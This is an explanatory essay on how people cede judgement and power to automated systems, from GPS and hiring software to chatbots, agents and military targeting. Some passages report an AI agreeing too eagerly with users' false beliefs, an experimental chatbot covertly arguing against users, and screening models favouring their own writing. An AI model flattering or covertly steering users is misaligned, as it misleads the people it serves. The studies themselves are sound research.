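In a study published in 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and the heaviest GPS users had declined the most. Heavy users didn't seem to have started out thinking their sense of direction was worse, which makes it more likely that GPS caused the decline, but 13 people are too few to be confident of that.

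For most people this loss is a nuisance when the phone's battery dies. It makes them more dependent, but it doesn't by itself give anyone power over them, and they can still buy a map or ask for directions.

London's taxi drivers had more to lose from navigation apps. To get a licence they must memorise about 25,000 streets, which usually takes years, and for a long time few other people could do the job as well. The apps let Uber drivers compete with them after far less training. The taxi drivers were as skilled as ever, but passengers needed their skill less, so in Kulveit and colleagues' terms they lost implicit influence.

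### Tyrol bans the detour

Tyrol, an Austrian state on a main route between Germany and Italy, gets many drivers who don't know its roads. Schmid (2026), a member of Austria's upper house who lives beside one of the busy routes, recalled that when the road between Nassereith and Obsteig closed, navigation devices sent the traffic down a lane too narrow in places for two cars to pass. Residents could hardly get in or out. In the village of Ellbögen, cars blocked the roads so completely after an accident that the emergency services had to send a helicopter.

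Since 2019 Tyrol has banned through traffic on busy travel days from leaving the motorway to avoid jams. It now has about 40 such bans. In 2026 those around Innsbruck applied on Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays from 1 May, according to Land Tirol's *Verkehrsbeschränkende Maßnahmen an starken Reisetagen im Großraum Innsbruck / Wipptal*.

Falkner (2026) told the Austrian parliament that officials had turned back 1.1 million vehicles in little more than a year. The villages might otherwise have had that much more traffic, though some drivers may have been counted more than once. A great many people still left the motorway despite the ban. Falkner, who was arguing for a new law, said that drivers ignore bans their navigation devices don't show.

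The law, in force since 24 April 2026, requires navigation services to include in their route planning the official traffic restrictions that authorities publish in a form software can read. A 2022 EU regulation already contained this duty, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, but Austria wrote it into national law and raised the maximum fine to €6,000. That is tiny for a company like Google, but the law may still work, because apps followed Leonia's closures without any threat of a fine.

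From 1 May 2026, Austria also let towns use cameras to enforce local driving bans. The cameras may record only number plates, places and times, and the authorities must promptly delete data on drivers who broke no rule, according to the Austrian Parliament's bill, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem die Straßenverkehrsordnung 1960 (36. StVO-Novelle), das Kraftfahrgesetz 1967*.

The law also limits how far Tyrol can restrict traffic. In 2026 the EU's highest court partly sided with Italy in a case over Austria's restrictions on the Brenner route, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Brenner-Blockaden gerügt* (2026). That case was mainly about lorries, so it doesn't settle whether the bans on cars are lawful.

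Ellbögen filled with holiday traffic without anyone choosing that outcome, because drivers wanted to reach Italy sooner and the companies wanted to give them the fastest route. Tyrol took back some control with road signs, and Austria can now fine a company whose app ignores them. The signs still depend on people to enforce them. The ban around Nassereith went unenforced for a time in the summer of 2026, until officials agreed to start turning cars back again on 15 August, according to *Ab Samstag werden Pkw wieder zurückgeschickt* (Daum, 2026).

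## Automated résumé screening and AI interviews, 2014 to 2026

Job applicants usually have less information than drivers who follow an app. They rarely learn whether a person or a program turned them down, and one of the best-known failures in automated hiring became public only because insiders talked to a reporter.

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars, according to Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were biased against women. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".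 They gave higher ratings to résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often.

Amazon corrected for these terms but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't use other stand-ins for gender. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The tool was fairly easy to give up because it didn't work, but one that found good engineers and had the same bias would have been harder to abandon.

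### From application to job offer

Large employers' hiring now often goes through stages like these:

1. **Parsing.** Software sorts the résumé into fields such as jobs, dates and skills. It may misread an unusual layout.
2. **Knock-out questions.** An applicant without a required nursing licence, for example, goes no further.
3. **Ranking.** Software scores the remaining applicants and sorts them.
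4. **Automated interview or test.** Applicants record answers, play assessment games or talk to an AI voice agent.
5. **Human choice.** A recruiter or manager considers those who are left and makes an offer.

One way to rank résumés is to have a language model convert the job description and each résumé into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The résumés whose lists are most similar to the job description's rank highest.

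Where managers have time for only a few interviews, ranking eliminates most applicants. For example, if 1,000 people apply for a job, 200 fail the knock-out questions and a recruiter reads only the top 50 résumés, the ranking has eliminated the other 750 people, though the software may never have marked any of them as rejected.

Recruiters who read every résumé may read them quickly. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé for software engineering jobs. It also cites a study in which recruiters at elite firms favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash.

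### Does the name on the résumé matter?

Researchers can test for discrimination by sending employers matching résumés under different names. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. A later study sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of America's largest companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points. Screening software therefore has to be compared with human recruiters who also discriminate.

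Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested résumé screening with three language models that turn text into numbers. They put 120 first names on 554 real résumés and matched them to 571 job descriptions. White-associated names had a statistically significant advantage in 85% of the tests and Black-associated names in 9%, according to the University of Washington (2024). Men's names had an advantage in 52% and women's in 11%.

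The 85% is a share of tests, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. The result also depended on how common the names were. When Wilson and Caliskan matched names for frequency differently, the group the models favoured in most tests could change.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 chatbot-style models for a yes or no answer on whether to invite fictitious applicants to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles identical except for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended inviting applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

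These gaps are small, and Gao and colleagues rightly call them unfair in either direction. An employer that updates its software could reverse the direction of the bias without knowing it, and applicants would have no way to find out.

Automation can also reduce discrimination. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study in which automated screening shrank the gap in interview invitations between men and women by almost two-thirds, compared with human recruiters.

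### Recruiters who follow the software

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. Whether human review corrects a biased tool depends on how readily reviewers disagree with its recommendations.

To find out, Wilson and colleagues had 528 people recruited online choose three of five candidates for a job. Two of the candidates were White, two belonged to one other racial group and were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to pick more people from one racial group than from the other. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

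| What the software recommended | Chance of picking mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% |
| Only the White candidates | 90% |
| Only the non-White candidates | 9% |

Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were influenced by them in some conditions. But most participants weren't professional recruiters, and the four good candidates were about equal, so participants could follow the software without choosing someone worse. They may have used it to break a tie. People would probably overrule the software more often if it recommended someone obviously worse, but real shortlists contain many near-ties, where a person's approval may add little protection.

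### Interviews by a voice agent

The best evidence on AI interviews comes from a firm that recruits call-centre workers in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied 70,884 applications the firm received between March and June 2025. The firm found 67,056 of them eligible and randomly assigned each to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent announced that it was an AI. A human recruiter reviewed every interview, along with the applicant's test scores, and decided whether to make an offer.

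| Share of all applicants assigned to each interviewer | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still employed a month later than interviews by human recruiters did. The firm's recruiters had mostly expected AI to do no better, and almost half predicted worse retention. More people were still employed because more had started work; in both groups, about 82% of those who started were still there after a month. In the revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no fall in new hires' productivity.

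The AI probably did well because it was more consistent. It covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, while human interviewers did so in a quarter of theirs. Another possible explanation is that recruiters were more generous when judging interviews they hadn't conducted. They knew which interviews the AI had done and gave those applicants higher scores.

Most applicants didn't seem to mind being interviewed by AI, and 78% of those given a choice chose it. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of the others. About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7% had technical faults. Recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

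Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study, though the researchers had registered their plan in advance. A bigger limitation is that this firm interviews nearly everyone eligible and hires anyone who is good enough, so an extra offer to one applicant doesn't reduce another's chances. Where 200 people compete for one post, better interviews can change who gets it but not how many people do. The firm also used AI only to conduct the interviews, and people still decided whom to hire.

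### Ten employers with one filter

Employers that share screening software create the same problem for applicants as a shared credit score does for borrowers. If ten employers each reject half of their applicants independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use an identical filter, the chance is 1 in 2. Applicants pass an average of five of the ten filters in both cases, but with the shared filter, half of them pass all ten and the other half pass none.

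Researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can also hurt employers, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than their own recruiters.

To see how, take two firms with one vacancy each and the same three applicants, of whom two are good and one is bad. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. In this invented example, the software is better than a recruiter at putting the bad applicant last:

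| Where the bad applicant is ranked | Recruiter | Software |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 28% |
| Last | 60% | 67% |

If both firms use the software, they hire its top two applicants, so one of them hires the bad applicant 33% of the time. If each uses its own recruiter, the first firm hires the bad applicant 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the second firm's recruiter chooses between one good applicant and the bad one, and picks the bad one 25% of the time. One of the firms therefore hires the bad applicant 10% + (90% × 25%) = 32.5% of the time, slightly less often than with the software, because the second recruiter's independent judgment outweighs the software's extra accuracy.

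Yet neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter. Each firm's own chance of hiring the bad applicant is:

| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| **You use a recruiter** | 16.3% | 16.9% |
| **You use the software** | 11.1% | 16.5% |

Each firm does better with the software whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in road traffic.

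The loss in this example is tiny and may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) examines a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But even when a market fills its jobs well, every employer can reject the same people.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, checked whether this happens in practice. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other players. Pymetrics used these models to recommend against 41.8% of applications, and employers typically rejected those. Jobs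 attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read them all.

Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten. That is more than chance would produce but far below the 50% for an identical filter at every job, mainly because most jobs had their own model. When the researchers ran all the models on everyone's game results, each applicant passed at least one, so the people rejected from all ten were not simply unsuited to every job. In a simulation where people applied more widely, they needed 25 applications to cut the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

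Human recruiters don't seem to produce this pattern. Bommasani and colleagues re-examined the experiment with 83,000 applications and found that its rejections looked like independent decisions. Human prejudice puts whole groups at a disadvantage, but recruiters disagree enough about individuals to give most people another chance. By contrast, pymetrics stored a person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance could affect almost a year of job hunting.

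### Applications that machines write

Applicants use AI too, and some have bots that apply to thousands of jobs for them. This can make sense for each applicant, especially if they need to send 25 applications to be reasonably sure that a person will consider one.

Sending more applications can't help everyone. If 1,000 people each send ten applications for 100 jobs, each employer gets 100 résumés, which take about 52 minutes to read at 31 seconds each. If everyone sends 100 applications, each employer gets 1,000 résumés and needs more than eight and a half hours. There are still only 100 jobs, so the average applicant's chance of getting one doesn't change. But employers have a stronger reason to have software read the résumés, which gives applicants a stronger reason to send even more.

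Cover letters also become less informative. When a tailored letter took an hour to write, few people wrote one for a job they didn't really want. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are keen, and 16 of them write a tailored letter, as do eight of the other 80. Two-thirds of the 24 letters then come from keen applicants. Once AI writes a tailored letter for all 100, the share falls to a fifth. The letters no longer help the employer tell who is keen, so keen applicants lose a way to stand out.

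Employers then have reason to rely more on things that are harder to fake, such as supervised tests, or on personal referrals, which favour people with connections. But AI writing helps some applicants, particularly capable workers who write badly. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites research in which software that helped people write their résumés increased their chances of being hired.

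Xu and colleagues studied what happens when the same language model writes and judges résumés. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, had several models write new versions, and asked the models to choose between versions. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. For example, if people who wrote their own had a 10% chance, applicants who used the employer's model had a 12.3 to 16% chance.

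Telling the models to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining several models' votes, reduced the preference by 17 to 63%. Employers could therefore easily reduce the problem if they knew about it. Applicants usually can't find out which model an employer uses, so they have to guess, much as video creators guess what a ranking algorithm will promote.

### Suing the software company

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

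The case against Workday could decide whether a company that supplies hiring software is responsible for discrimination, or only the employers who use it. SafeRent raised a similar defence, arguing that landlords were responsible. In July 2024 the judge ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim.

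In June 2026 a federal judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, 2026). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply, a position the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). These rulings let the case continue but don't establish that the software discriminates.

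Newer lawsuits take different approaches. In August 2025 Arshon Harper sued an employer, the radio company Sirius XM, alleging that its screening software disadvantaged Black applicants like him. In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold, which scores applicants for employers. They argue that its scores are legally similar to credit reports, so applicants should have the right to see them and correct mistakes. If they win, applicants could challenge a bad score without first proving discrimination.

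### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law covers only tools that replace human judgment or largely outweigh it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so the employers without reports hadn't necessarily broken the law.

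The city mostly waited for complaints, but applicants can hardly complain if they don't know that software screened them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had received two complaints in about two years. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

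Even an employer who complies may miss discrimination, because the city lets some audits pool data from several employers. American regulators usually look more closely if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Across all the jobs in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, about 11% of the jobs with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and roughly a quarter of applications from Black applicants had gone to those jobs. Comparing group averages also can't reveal when every employer's software rejects the same person.

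## Work and decisions handed to language models, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People can ask this language model about almost anything, and they mostly choose to use it, whereas résumé-screening software makes one kind of decision about people who usually didn't ask for it. A person might use ChatGPT in one day to fix a spreadsheet, answer a landlord's letter and think about whether to leave a partner. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026.

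A chatbot looks a little like the householder's thermostat, in that the user picks the task, gets the benefit and can stop at any time, but the company that trains the model influences every answer. In one common method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones people prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. The chatbot therefore learns partly from what pleased other people, as a recommender feed does.

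### Asking for help and handing over the task

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) found that 73% of messages were unrelated to work by June 2025. About half of all messages were requests for information or advice, and 40% were requests to produce something, such as text or code. In about two-thirds of requests for help with writing, users supplied their own text for the model to edit, translate or criticise.

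Gallup (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

To track how much people delegate, Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with its model, Claude, into two groups. In "automation", the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and gives little further input. In "augmentation", the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn from it.

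| Conversations in Claude's chat service | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |

The share of conversations in which Claude completes an instruction with almost no back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39%, then fell to 32%. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). People who had used Claude for at least six months handed over whole tasks less often than newer users. Experience doesn't seem to make chat users more passive, though people who disliked the results may have stopped using Claude and so be missing from the data.

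The chat figures leave out a lot of delegation that happens elsewhere. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found automation in 77% of uses by businesses that had built Claude into their own software. That share had fallen sharply by February 2026. But by then much of this traffic came from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and splits each job into many small requests, so the two figures may not be comparable.

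People can hand over more tasks overall even as the share they hand over in chat falls. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chatbot and hand over 45 of them completely. A year later, they give 50 of the 100 tasks to an agent, including 30 of the 45 they used to hand over, and the agent does each one from a single instruction. They now hand over 15 of the 50 tasks left in the chatbot, or 30%, but 65 of the 100 across both products.

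Anthropic (2026) reported in June that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human instruction. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chats on average. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A gap remained when both products ran the same model, so how much people delegate depends partly on product design.

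### Agents that work unsupervised

Most tasks people give agents are still short. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Code typically worked for less than a minute before stopping. But the longest 0.1% of these stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they watched for trouble instead of checking every step.

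AI agents become harder to monitor for problems as they produce more work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they rely on more software to decide what a person should look at, as Christiano expected in 2019.

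Anthropic is an extreme case, because it sells the agents and has rebuilt its work around them. It has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found something similar in interviews at 58 other companies that use Claude, which reported few layoffs but less hiring. A fall in hiring is easy to overlook because nobody is dismissed. It may weaken the position of job seekers well before it affects people who already have jobs.

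In the June report, Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own jobs. People who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, perhaps because they benefit from delegating or because optimists delegate more. About 30% of the sample worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, so the sample doesn't represent employees in general.

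### How much text machines write

Usage data come from the companies that sell the models, but outsiders can look for traces in published text. Some words became much more common after ChatGPT appeared. Suppose "meticulous" occurs in 1% of reports by people and 11% of reports by a language model. If it occurs in 3% of this year's reports, a model probably wrote about a fifth of them. Researchers make this kind of estimate using many words together. They can estimate the share of model-written documents in a large collection but can't reliably tell whether a model wrote any one document.

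Weixin Liang and colleagues used this approach in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) and estimated that by late 2024 models had written or substantially edited up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases, about 18% in consumers' complaints about financial companies and 14% in United Nations press releases. Growth had levelled off by then. The method misses text that people revised heavily, so the plateau might also mean that the models' style had become harder to detect.

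Using a model for peer review affects who holds power more than using one for a press release, because reviewers help decide which research gets published. An earlier study by Liang and colleagues estimated that models had substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. Some reviewers may have used a model only to tidy their English, while others may have let it judge the paper, and word counts can't distinguish these uses.

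### Do chatbots distort their users' judgement?

*Who's in Charge*, led by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, looked for distorted beliefs, judgements and actions in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used language models to grade the conversations without staff having to read them. Two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

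The study distinguishes three ways a conversation can mislead someone. Its running example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

| What the AI may distort | In the forest example | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The resident comes to think the forest is only scrubland | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgements | The AI pressures the resident into a view of nature they don't really hold | A user trusts only the AI's moral guidance |
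| Actions | The AI drafts a public comment that doesn't reflect the resident's position | A user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common, at 0.076%. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

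Usually a user suggested the false belief, Claude agreed too eagerly, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user then built on it. Claude rarely invented the belief itself. In other conversations, users asked for the exact wording of messages to a partner and apparently sent what Claude wrote.

These percentages measure the potential for harm, not actual harm. A doctor knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions, so the potential to mislead exists even if the doctor does exactly what the patient would want. A chat transcript seldom shows what a user values or what happened afterwards. For example, someone who copies a model-written breakup message word for word may have wanted to say exactly that.

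Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some said "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. The researchers consider these figures probable lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. But grading errors could also inflate the figures. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations, this sample would contain about 750 false alarms, slightly more than the roughly 720 cases of distorted belief it found.

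The trend over time comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise came soon after Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, which suggests that the release was not the only cause.

A shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole rise either, because the rate also went up within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 are complaints about bad code. If better models cut the complaints to 200, the worrying share rises from 2% to 2.9%, even though the number of worrying conversations is still 20.

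Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users later regretted something they had done, but users who had adopted a false belief still tended to rate the conversations favorably. This is a problem for a company that trains its model on ratings. YouTube had a similar problem when viewers gave flat-Earth videos five stars.

The study tested whether the training method makes Claude more likely to take over the user's judgement. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite bad advice, and one of Anthropic's preference models scored them. Choosing the highest-scoring answers neither reduced nor substantially increased the rate of answers that took over the user's judgement.

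### Losing a skill

According to Sharma and colleagues, people can lose a skill without being disempowered, as when drivers who use GPS lose some of their sense of direction. In their account, the loss disempowers someone only if they needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software at four Polish centres that introduced it in late 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

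The drop is surprising because each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study wasn't randomized, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. A heavier workload might also have made doctors less thorough. The study doesn't show that patients do worse when the software is on, since the software may find more growths than an unaided doctor would.

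This loss of skill could matter more than a driver's because hospitals rely on doctors to catch the software's mistakes. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas alone is probably also worse at noticing one that the software missed. The doctor would still sign the report, but the patient would have less reason to trust the signature. Anthropic's survey found that people who delegated heavily felt they were learning as much as other users, but such self-assessments can't rule out a similar decline.

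### Persuasion by chatbot

Language models can be very persuasive when someone agrees to argue with them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaded people more reliably than the experts did, even when the experts chose the topic and prepared in advance. It also raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

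The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why there is so little sign of this power outside experiments. One answer may be that people seldom sit down for a political argument with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they don't. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots:

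| What people used | Shift in opinion on an economic policy |
|---|---|
| An ordinary chatbot for eight weeks | Comparison group |
| A chatbot that covertly argued against their view whenever the topic came up | 1 percentage point |
| An ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot's effect was 0.034 standard deviations, less than a third of the 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues measured for people who switched on X's algorithmic feed. The comparison is rough, because the studies covered different subjects, but it suggests that a ranking algorithm can have more political influence than a chatbot secretly trying to persuade. Unlike a feed, which shows politics to people who didn't ask for it, this chatbot could only try to persuade people after they brought up politics themselves.

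The result is reassuring about a single policy, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot that slants all its answers the same way, or about people who seek political advice and trust it.

### Ministers, judges and officials

Politicians also consult chatbots by choice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. Critics objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. An analysis cited in *Who's in Charge* found wording in the speeches of British members of parliament suggesting that they were using AI to write them. In both cases the politicians can ignore the AI's suggestions, and voters can still remove them from office.

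In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public contracts, aiming to prevent corruption. Rama remained legally responsible for the system, and its title shows very little about who chooses the winning bids.

In early 2025 an engineer at the US Department of Government Efficiency wrote a program that used a language model to mark contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs as "munchable", meaning candidates for cancellation. ProPublica (2025) reported that the program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The program valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

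The department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts by the time of the report. The department said staff had reviewed the decisions, and the engineer acknowledged the program's flaws. But the model's list determined which contracts had to be defended, and veterans who depended on the contracted services had no part in writing the model's instructions.

Courts have a better chance of catching such errors because each side has a reason to read a ruling closely, though someone with a weak case and no lawyer might not notice them. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes, including quotations that didn't exist. The judges later explained that an intern and a law clerk had used AI to prepare drafts.

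### The strike on Minab

The most serious dispute over official use concerns the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, a military system made by Palantir that uses AI to help find and select targets, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The accounts of what went wrong differ:

- US officials quoted in the press blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).
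- The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
- Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

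These accounts could all be true. Outdated information can lead a person to the wrong target with or without AI, and a person may formally approve a target without having time to check it. The average of 86 seconds doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people can review targets at once and some reviews may have begun much earlier. Investigators would need to know what the system recommended, what the reviewers saw and whether they could realistically have refused. Until the Pentagon publishes that information, Minab isn't firm evidence that a machine in effect made the decision.

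### The November 2026 argument over handing decisions to AI

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once this is safe. She also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February 2026 he said people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

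Supporters of handing over decisions point to self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars crash less often than human drivers do, it makes sense for people to drive less. The argument is strong for driving because anyone can count crashes. It is much weaker for distributing an economy's resources, where people disagree about what a good result would be and no simple count could settle the disagreement.

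Rival executives objected to the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

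Amodei rejected any surrender of free will and replied that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. He meant that they talk about human control without much changing what they build. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

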